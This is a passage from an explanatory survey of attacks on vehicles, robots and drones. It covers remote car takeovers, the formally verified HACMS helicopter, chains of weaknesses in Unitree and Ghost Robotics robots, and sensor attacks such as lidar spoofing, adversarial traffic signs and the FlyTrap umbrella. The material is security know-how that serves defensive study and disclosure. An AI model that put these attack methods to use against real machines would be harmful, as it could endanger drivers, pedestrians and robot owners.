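Critics replied that someone who can get inside a car can just as easily cut the brake lines. The same group, from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, answered them in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011). The researchers took control of the same model through a doctored music file on a CD, a mechanic's diagnostic tool, Bluetooth and the car's built-in phone. The phone attack worked at any distance, because the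 attacker only had to call the car.

The flaw in the phone unit came from a mismatch between two suppliers' programs. One could pass on packets of up to 1,024 bytes, but the program that received them was written for packets of up to about 100. An overlong packet overwrote neighbouring memory and let the caller run their own code. Checkoway and colleagues found nearly all the flaws they reported at boundaries between different companies' code, where each company's part might work as intended on its own.

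Neither paper named the carmaker. Andy Greenberg later reported in *Wired* that it was General Motors, and that the company took almost five years to protect its cars fully. In 2013 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek controlled a Toyota and a Ford with a laptop inside the car. Toyota responded that its concern was wireless attacks from outside, and that it considered its systems secure against them.

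Miller and Valasek made that position hard to defend in July 2015. Working from Miller's home, they cut the power of a Jeep Cherokee that Greenberg was driving at 70 miles per hour on a motorway near St. Louis. They got in over the mobile network, through the entertainment unit. That unit could not send control messages itself, but it was connected to a second chip that could. The second chip acted as a barrier between entertainment and control, but it accepted replacement software without checking where it came from, so the attackers were able to rewrite it.

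Three days after the *Wired* article, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, although it said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution. Owners received a USB stick with new software. The mobile operator also blocked the traffic the attack used, which protected cars whose owners never installed the update. After the recall, carmakers had to treat remote control as a practical risk. *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025) lists remote control of steering, braking and acceleration among the documented attacks on transport.

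More recent attacks often start at the manufacturer's servers and bypass the car's network. Elbalad News' *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط* reported in November 2026 that Shubham Shah and Sam Curry used a car's number plate to find the owner's account, then sent commands as if from the owner's phone. They could locate the car, unlock it and start its engine, but could not steer, brake or accelerate it while it was moving. The company, which they did not name, fixed the flaws about two hours after their report.

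Some newer products are still built on the old assumption that any sender is legitimate. Patrick Forck noticed that his in-car remote for trailer brakes kept connecting to other people's trailers. iTnews' *Hackers can slam on Bluetooth-connected trailer brakes, researchers find* reports that he and Jeremy McCarthy then found that the Australian company Elecbrakes' controllers obeyed brake commands from any Bluetooth device within 10 to 100 metres. The commands also had no sequence numbers, so an attacker could record a genuine one and replay it. Elecbrakes released new software in July 2026, but owners have to start the update themselves. By November, 60 to 70% of the controllers still connecting to the company had the latest version. Elecbrakes knew of no damage or injury.

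### The HACMS helicopter

Patching removes flaws that somebody has found. In 2012 DARPA, the American military's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether engineers could use mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of flaws in advance. Its teams worked on a small quadcopter, ground vehicles and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

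The aircraft teams built on seL4, a kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program may use. In most systems the kernel is huge, and a single exploitable mistake in it can give an attacker control of the whole system. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code when its developers completed their first proof in 2009, compared with many millions in Linux.

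The separation works as follows:

1. The designer divides the software into components, such as the camera, the radio link and the part that sends commands to the flight controls.
2. The kernel gives each component a set of permissions called capabilities. A capability might allow a component to use a block of memory or send messages to another component. Components cannot forge or alter capabilities.
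3. Whenever a component tries to use memory or send a message, the kernel and the processor's memory protection check for the matching capability and refuse if there is none.
4. If an attacker takes over the camera software completely, they get the camera's capabilities and nothing more.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on the kernel's code being correct. The seL4 team wrote an exact description of what the kernel should do and proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code does this for every possible input. Later proofs showed that a kernel matching the description enforces the separation, and that on some processors the compiled program matches the C code. The first proof took about 20 person-years and was about 200,000 lines long. While working on it, the team found 144 mistakes in the C code that testing had missed.

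Engineers concentrated on the helicopter's mission computer and did not prove the whole helicopter correct. This computer handles the camera and the link to the ground station, and passes commands to the flight controls. They ran its software on seL4 and kept the camera's software, including its ordinary Linux system, in a separate compartment. They assumed that an attacker might take over this compartment, so they gave it no capability for anything that affects the flight.

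DARPA hired professional hackers to test the designs. At the start of the programme, the hackers could take over the unmodified quadcopter. In the summer of 2015 they attacked the Little Bird, starting with control of one part of its computer system, as though they had already broken in. Kevin Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) reports that they failed to reach flight control in six weeks.

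A flight in February 2017 repeated the test in the air, with a safety pilot on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that hostile camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

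Six weeks without success is limited evidence by itself, because another team might have found a way. The proof is stronger evidence, since it covers attacks that nobody tried. The attack team's work was still useful for testing the proof's assumptions.

### What the proof leaves out

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code matches its specification, under certain assumptions. It does not protect against false sensor data, because a correct kernel would still pass a spoofed position to the navigation software.

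The hardware also has to behave as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory without permission. No kernel proof could have detected this flaw, because every such proof assumed that the processor enforced the permissions. A program can also leak a secret through how long an operation takes, and the main seL4 proofs don't cover timing.

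The designer can also get the description or the division of permissions wrong. If someone gave the camera a capability to send messages to the flight controls because it was convenient during testing, the kernel will allow those messages. An attacker can also use legitimate routes. The ground station must be able to command the helicopter, so anyone who steals the station's keys can command it too.

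Bulusu identifies mismatches between formal models and the running software as one of four main gaps in current defences. Over-the-air updates add to the problem, because engineers must redo the affected parts of the proof whenever they change the proven code.

Even with these limits, separation blocks attacks like the one on the Jeep, in which a flaw in an unimportant component led to control of an important one. Most commercial robots sold since then have far weaker separation.

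### Unitree's G1 and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several robots from the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gives an attacker complete control of two of the company's four-legged models and two of its humanoids. Later that year a talk in the programme of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, described a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let the speakers take over any G1, one of the company's humanoids, that was connected to the internet.

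Olivier Laflamme found two further routes into the research version, the G1 EDU, and published them on 27 August 2026 in a write-up called *UniBLEed*. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that he had worked on the robot for about three months. One route starts from a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi, as Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, explains. The other starts over Bluetooth and combined several weaknesses:

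- The robot accepted a first set-up message from any device in range.
- Further messages needed a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service gave out a robot's key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot.
- With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network that he controlled.
- A fixed block of memory for the network's name could overflow, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) records as the step that led to full control.

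The last step involves the same kind of mistake as the one in the car phone of 2011. Both routes lead to the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker. A Russian account, Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), adds that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before publication. An attacker now needs access to the owner's account or a key obtained earlier. Fixing the robot's own software took longer. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm that a fixed version existed (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that Unitree released one on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this himself.

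On 27 July 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, about a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. A single flaw let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control pages without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it and use its emergency stop. A second flaw let an attacker with a modified app join an operator's session unnoticed. A third let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control.

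The advisory says that nobody had reported a solution, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found the same in December. INCIBE had already published an advisory with the same title in October 2025, about three other flaws in the Vision 60, one of them critical. The 2026 attacks require access to the robot's network, so a strong Wi-Fi password would help, but there is no other defense if an attacker gets past it.

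### Takeovers that spread

Robots of the same model run the same software, so they usually share the same flaws. An attacker can exploit a shared flaw to trigger a common-cause failure at will, and the problem is worse if the robots also share a secret, such as a password. Makris found that every Yarbo robot mower, a machine of over 200 pounds with cutting blades, had the same administrator password. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that this gave him control of every active mower in the world, and that owners couldn't permanently change the password because each update restored it. Yarbo repaired some flaws in its app but had not fixed the most serious ones, which were in the mower itself.

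Each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate, but the permissions were so broad that one vacuum's certificate could be used to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. A researcher using the name tokay0 tested this on two vacuums he had bought. He also monitored one region for 24 hours and saw replies linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that this figure counts machines seen on the network, not hacked ones. The manufacturer fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

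In both cases an attacker would work through a central service, which the company can repair or switch off. Malware that passes directly from robot to robot can spread without such a service. Laflamme showed that a compromised G1 could automatically attack another G1 within Bluetooth range, and he tested this on two robots in one room.

His test shows that one robot can infect another. How far an outbreak would spread depends on R, the average number of new robots that each infected robot compromises before someone cleans or isolates it. If R is 2, one infected robot leads to 2 new infections in the first round and 1,024 in the tenth. If R is 0.5, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 robots, including the first. R depends on how often robots come near each other and how quickly owners react, so a test with two robots can't measure it. Humanoids in separate laboratories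 probably meet too seldom for an outbreak to grow, but one could grow in a warehouse with hundreds of identical machines.

*Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by Nick Aleks on MAVLink, a message format that many drones use to communicate with their operators. Drones in a fleet are in constant contact, and Aleks proposes infecting one and using it to attack the others or the ground station, which already trust it to some degree. The summary reports no test results. Such an attack would threaten the operator's computer, which is usually seen as a safe place from which to deal with a faulty drone. An infected drone may also hold a valid signing key, so the ground station should treat incoming data as possibly hostile, as the HACMS teams did with the camera.

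### What a database of flaws can measure

In 2019 Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, presented a catalogue for robots, arguing that such databases help researchers disclose flaws responsibly and encourage companies to repair them. A larger one opened on 2 December 2026. It comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, and covers robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, with data up to 16 November:

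| Question | Records examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker use the flaw over a network or from nearby? | 1,134, all types | 897 (79.1%) |
| Does the attacker have to touch the hardware? | 1,134, all types | 8 (0.7%) |
| Can an attacker use it over a network with no login and no action by the user? | 255, robots only | 167 (65.5%) |
| Is there confirmed evidence of a fix? | 255, robots only | 127 (49.8%) |
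| Could it seriously affect physical safety? | 255, robots only | 81 (31.8%), in the group's own judgement |

The 79.1% and 49.8% figures come from different sets of records, so they don't show that half of all remotely usable flaws have no fix. A company may also have repaired a flaw without announcing it, which would leave the flaw with no confirmed fix. For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%. On CTFtime, the related Robotic Hacking Village lists researchers at the security company VicOne as its organisers. VicOne helped build the database and sells protection for such machines, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

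A count of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of how often anyone attacks robots, because it depends on which machines researchers choose to examine. A popular research robot may have a long list mainly because so many people have one. Most of the recent cases above have no known victim. INCIBE marks the three Vision 60 flaws of 2026 as not exploited. In May 2026 a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' factory arms scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* reports that the American authorities knew of no attack that used it. The score reflects how much damage the flaw could allow and how easy it is to exploit, not how likely anyone is to use it.

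The figures may also miss real attacks. Criminals and armed forces don't publish the flaws they use, and many robots keep too few records for their owners to notice an intrusion. Some attackers need no software flaw. The man who attacked the Maroochy sewage system, for example, used stolen equipment and knowledge from his former job.

### Cheaper searches for flaws

Laflamme needed about three months, and the car researchers needed teams of specialists. AI systems are reducing the time and expertise required. In February 2026 the engineer Sammy Azdoufal was using AI to build an app to drive his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that he gained access to 6,700 vacuums around the world, including their live video and floor plans. The access controls on DJI's servers were so weak that the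 case provides little evidence of how well AI finds subtle flaws. But it shows that someone with no plan to attack anything can now find, by accident, a flaw that affects a whole fleet.

Companies and public agencies have measured the effect more directly. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, along with many that the organisers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models, searching a body of code without hints, found 11 of 21 known bugs that don't crash the program, a kind that older automated tools often miss. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the models also found more than a hundred new errors in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. These are Anthropic's figures for its own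 product, though Linux's maintainers were repairing the bugs.

Defenders can run the same searches before they release a product, and they have the source code, which an outside attacker may not. But after finding a flaw, the company has to write a fix, test it on a machine that can hurt people, and install it on every robot, while an attacker can begin as soon as they find one flaw. A company can fix a server within hours, as in the number-plate case, but fixing equipment in the field may take months. Yarbo's mowers and the Vision 60 still had serious flaws with no fix. Faster searches therefore help defenders most where they can also update quickly.

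### Security rules and their dates

For a long time, the law left security decisions mostly to manufacturers. Five sets of rules now govern many of those decisions in Europe, and one of them applies well beyond Europe.

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a carmaker's security management and of each vehicle type | In force January 2021; in the EU, new types from July 2022 and all new vehicles from July 2024 |
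| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security work over a vehicle's whole life; voluntary | Published August 2021 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, updates and reporting for connected products | In force December 2024; reporting from 11 September 2026; most duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Control systems that outside interference cannot make dangerous | 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, after the delay |

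Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to assess, reduce and test for the risks to each vehicle type, watch for attacks after the sale, and report to the authority at least once a year. It does not prescribe a technology such as message authentication. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do the work, from the first threat analysis to scrapping the car, and carmakers use it as evidence for their approval. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it would have had to redesign the car's electronics to comply with the regulation.

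The Cyber Resilience Act covers most other connected products, including household robots. Companies may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw, and they normally have to provide security updates for at least five years. A shared password like Yarbo's would be very hard to reconcile with these duties. The Act excludes cars covered by vehicle approval rules and products made only for defence.

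Its reporting duty may eventually provide some of the information that a database of flaws cannot. Since September 2026, a manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours. The reports are not public, though, and they leave out attacks that manufacturers don't notice.

Article 15 of the AI Act is the only rule in the table that mentions attacks on learned models. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including with poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved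 the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 15 largely doesn't apply to cars, because the AI Act leaves them to the vehicle approval rules. Regulation 155 sets no specific test for a camera system that misreads an altered road sign.

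## From 2013: inputs made to mislead sensors and perception

Even if nobody can break into a machine's software, anyone nearby can change what its sensors pick up. An attacker can disturb the sensor itself so that it outputs a wrong measurement, or place something in front of it that the software misreads. Better shielding helps against the first kind of attack but not the second, because in the second the sensor's measurement is correct.

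### Sound and laser pulses

In 2015 Son and co-authors played tones at 15 types of gyroscope chip and found that seven resonated at certain pitches. They then flew two drones with vulnerable chips, each with a small speaker attached, and one of the drones crashed in all 20 trials. Sound weakens with distance, so an attacker on the ground would need a much louder source.

Lidar is open to a similar attack with light. It sends out a laser pulse, measures the time t until the echo returns, and calculates the distance as ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A strong false pulse that arrives 33 billionths of a second before the real echo makes an object seem 5 metres closer. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) made the first security study of lidar perception in driverless cars, in which they tried to create a false obstacle just in front of the vehicle. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception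 in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a phantom car 5 to 8 metres ahead would probably make a fast-moving vehicle brake hard, and make a vehicle waiting at traffic lights stay there and block the road.

An attacker who wants to put a false point in a chosen place has to know where the lidar is scanning at each instant. Many newer lidars vary their timing at random, which defeats this attack. Erasing an object requires less knowledge, because the attacker just floods the lidar with rapid pulses and the real echoes get lost among the false ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) notes that the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, so software can't simply filter them out. Its proposed defence reconstructs the scene from the full waveform of the returning light.

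Some lidars also send their pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject echoes that don't have that gap. Manufacturers introduced this "pulse fingerprinting" to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), explain that rapid false pulses sometimes match the gap by chance, and that this happens more often at higher pulse rates. A longer sequence of pulses would be harder to match, but it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

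Mirrors bypass fingerprinting because they reflect the lidar's own light. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to create phantom obstacles and hide real ones, which caused dangerous driving decisions in Autoware, an open-source driving program. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used moving mirrors to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, and its tests included a lidar with fingerprinting. According to *MirrorGuard* (2026), the materials for a mirror attack cost tens of dollars. Its defence searches each scan for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then removes the phantom points they cause. It uses only data the lidar already provides, so owners could add it to existing vehicles.

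### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a learned model misread it. Szegedy and co-authors described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. Yan and Yin (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* that the change can be too small for people to see.

Suppose that a model f should give image x the label y, and that L measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

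maximise L( f(x + δ), y ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The limit ε keeps the change to each pixel small. Engineers train a model by calculating how each of its weights affects L and adjusting the weights to reduce L. An attacker who has the model can do the same calculation for the pixels and adjust them to increase L.

Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 typically shifts the total by only about 0.004, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who chooses the direction for each pixel can make every change move the total the same way, shifting it by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.5. A classifier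 can therefore withstand random noise very well and still fail against an attack that changes each pixel by the same amount.

A printed pattern must also fit on the object alone, use colours a printer can reproduce, and work in different light and from many distances and angles. The attacker therefore simulates many views of the object and maximises the average of L over them. The pattern usually has to be much bolder than a digital one, so people can notice it, but they may take it for graffiti or decoration.

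### The dispute over moving cars

Lu and co-authors doubted that such patterns would matter to a moving car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they photographed altered images from different distances and angles, and the model classified most of the photographs correctly. A car would therefore misread an altered stop sign for only a small part of its approach. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, and suggested that adversarial examples might otherwise be just a curiosity.

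In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and co-authors put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern optimised to mislead a classifier from many views. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply from Lu's group, argued that this classifier had an easier job than a car does. A classifier receives a picture of one sign and names it, while a detector must first find the sign in a whole street scene. The group changed its view within months. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns that misled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, and some of these worked as physical objects.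 The alterations had to be large.

Once both sides had shown that physical patterns could fool detectors, researchers asked whether they could also fool the systems in cars on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs had consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. Nobody knew whether other cars would react the same way.

### Tests on four commercial cars

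Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. One could read stop signs, two could read 25 mph speed limit signs, and one could read both. The team had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised their patterns against two publicly available detectors and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. Three published attacks, two detectors and five pairings of a car with a sign gave 30 combinations. The team tried each one three times, driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright daylight.

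In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign correctly every time. In the other two, attacks that researchers had published years earlier hid a stop sign from one car on sale in every run. The other three cars resisted every attack tested. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested patterns on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think that one reason is the cars' memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed during every part of the approach. To make it register a false sign, they need to succeed only once. If the approach has m parts, and the attack succeeds in part i with probability fᵢ, the chances are

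hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

creating a false one: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

If an attacker has a 50% chance of fooling each of the five parts, they have a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of creating a false one.

The team then recalculated the success of three published hiding attacks against the research models they were designed for, using printed patterns outdoors at up to 30 metres.

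| Attack | Average success per frame | Calculated chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's stickers (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| "SIB" (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| "FTE" (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The stickers worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Lu's objection that a pattern works only from some distances therefore still largely held, even for an attack designed to overcome it.

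The calculation treats the parts of an approach as independent, which they probably aren't. If the light lets a pattern work at 30 metres, the pattern will probably work at 20 too, so the true chance of hiding a sign may be higher than the table shows. Memory also can't explain why the cars differed, because the car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that failed had it.

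The team calculated that SIB patterns shown to unfamiliar models had a 64.2% chance of creating a false sign and a 12.4% chance of hiding a real one. This suggests that false signs are the greater risk, but the team tested only hidden signs on the cars. Someone could put up an ordinary fake stop sign or remove a real one without knowing anything about machine learning, so an adversarial pattern has an advantage only if drivers and road crews don't recognise it as tampering.

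### Lidar attacks at driving speed

Earlier attacks on moving lidars had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h and from at most about 15 metres away. Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar by the infrared light it emits and keeps a laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. In an earlier study of nine commercial lidars, Sato had found weaknesses in both older and newer designs, as Newswise's *autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* describes.

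On a private test road, the team drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres.

Against a lidar with fingerprinting, the team used an attack that fires only while the lidar scans the target area. The laser can cool in between, so it can send pulses much faster. The attack hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres, and half the time at 20 to 30 metres. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, so that result is hard to interpret.

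No driving software controlled the car in those tests, so the team also tested a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware and had an older lidar. It stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable SUV when there was no attack, but under attack it failed to detect the SUV and drove into it at 5 km/h. In another test, the attackers created a phantom wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and remained stationary for as long as the attack lasted.

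Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, and their tests support each step separately, but nobody has shown the whole sequence at 60 km/h. The vehicle that crashed detected obstacles with lidar, while a commercial robotaxi also has cameras, radar and perhaps its own countermeasures. The attack equipment is expensive, and the team assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height.

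### From a misreading to a crash

A detector's error must pass through several more stages before it changes how a vehicle drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested leading stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system, and none of them made the vehicle run the sign. The attacks' designers had not allowed for how quickly a sign grows in the picture as the car approaches, or for how the car moves and brakes. When the researchers included both in the attacks' optimisation, traffic violations became far more frequent.

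Tracking, one of these later stages, links detections from frame to frame and can keep an object in the car's internal picture briefly after the detector misses it. If a tracker keeps missed objects for half a second at 20 frames per second, an attack that succeeds for nine frames in a row has no effect. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones.

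*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, explains when a laser attack that hides an obstacle can cause a collision. The system must rely on lidar more than on its other sensors, and the attack must be almost continuous, still work at close range and follow a moving target. An attack that creates a phantom obstacle has to meet fewer conditions, because a few frames can be enough to trigger hard braking. Making a vehicle stop unnecessarily is therefore easier than making it hit something, although sudden braking can also cause a crash if another car is close behind.

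### A patterned umbrella that draws drones in

When a drone follows a person by camera, an attacker who misleads its software can affect its movement more directly. The software draws a box round the person, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed an umbrella with patterns that make the software draw the box round a small part of the pattern instead. The drone then flies closer, as if the person were moving away.

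The height of an object in a picture is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. If the false box is a fraction s of its correct height, the drone restores the original size by moving from distance d to s × d. With s = 0.5, a drone at 12 metres moves in to 6 metres. The team also designed patterns with ever smaller details, so that s keeps falling as the drone gets nearer.

The attack worked best when the researchers knew the tracking model. Patterns designed to keep shrinking the box brought the drone within half a metre in every run with two models, while ordinary patterns never did. For safety, the team carried the drone by hand and moved it until the box regained its original size.

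They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what software was inside.

| Drone | Starting distance | Flights in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 within 9 m, the range of a net gun; 3 of these within 6 m; none within 0.5 m |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | 6 within 0.5 m, close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | 8 within 0.5 m |

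Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones. Its pattern looks rather like a standing person, and it had also worked best against unfamiliar research models. The trackers may simply have followed a smaller figure that resembled a person. The explanation makes little difference to a drone's owner, and a simple decoy is easier to make than a pattern tailored to one model.

Xie and colleagues note that the attacker may have the better cause, such as someone a stalker is following with a drone. They told the manufacturers about the weakness before publishing.

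### Stripes, scratches and tape

Many robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. The software matches each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one, and the shift between them gives the distance:

distance = F × B / shift,

where F is the focal length in pixels and B is the space between the cameras. With F = 1,000 and B = 0.12 metres, a shift of 12 pixels means 10 metres. Now suppose that the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. A stripe matches its neighbour as well as it matches itself, so the software may pick a shift of 16 pixels and place the object at 7.5 metres, or pick 8 pixels and place it at 15.

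University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeating visual patterns can mislead both traditional algorithms and learned models. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that ordinary repeating patterns can have the same effect, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker.

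Printed patterns can have this effect too. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeated textures that misled depth software on a computer worked poorly when printed, but much better with regular gaps between them. Its striped patches also misled the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) made textures that look right from both cameras in a stereo pair at once, and tested their effect on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform.

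Other attacks alter what reaches the sensor without changing the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put a dotted, nearly transparent sticker on the camera lens, so the attacker didn't have to alter every object of interest. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) scratched a glass cover over one of the two cameras in a RealSense unit. This made the depth readings wrong even though the other camera had a clear view, because the software calculates depth from the shift between the two pictures. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes a Munich group's attack, which shifts the view of a lidar or camera with a piece of tape. The attacker needs to reach the sensor, but that is easy on a parked car, and owners seldom inspect their sensors. A cleaning or inspection routine would probably find the tape.

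Attackers can interfere from a distance with the thermal cameras that vehicles use at night and in fog. According to heise online's *Study*, another University of Florida team used heat sources to create phantom obstacles without touching the camera.

### Combining cameras and lidar

Comparing lidar data with the camera picture can expose a phantom obstacle that appears only in the lidar data. But a camera measures direction much better than distance. The picture of a real car places it somewhere within a cone that runs from the lens through the car and beyond. An attacker can add false lidar points elsewhere in that cone, where they still agree with the picture, and so make the system perceive the car at the wrong distance. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* calls this a frustum attack. It worked against three designs that use lidar alone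 and three that combine it with a camera, and three specialised lidar defences failed to detect it.

One object can also mislead cameras and lidar at the same time. In 2021 Cao and co-authors optimised the shape of 3D-printed obstacles so that systems combining the two sensors failed to detect them, and reported success rates of more than 90%.

The designer must also decide what the vehicle does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide an obstacle but only one to create a phantom. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking reverses this. Adding a sensor therefore makes one of these attacks harder and the other easier, unless the system can work out which sensor is wrong.

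### Checking consistency over time

Some defences check whether the camera's view changes plausibly from one moment to the next. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against three of these defences, first with the original patterns and then with patterns they had redesigned to pass each check.

PercepGuard raises an alarm if the tracked box has moved or changed size over the last ten frames in a way that doesn't fit a pedestrian. It detected 60.7% of the original attacks but only 2.8% of the redesigned ones. VOGUES compares the tracked box with the output of a separate person detector and checks the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%, while an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would often raise false alarms for umbrellas too. VisionGuard, which uses the drone's own motion, missed the attack at every threshold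 tried, even those at which normal tracking raised an alarm.

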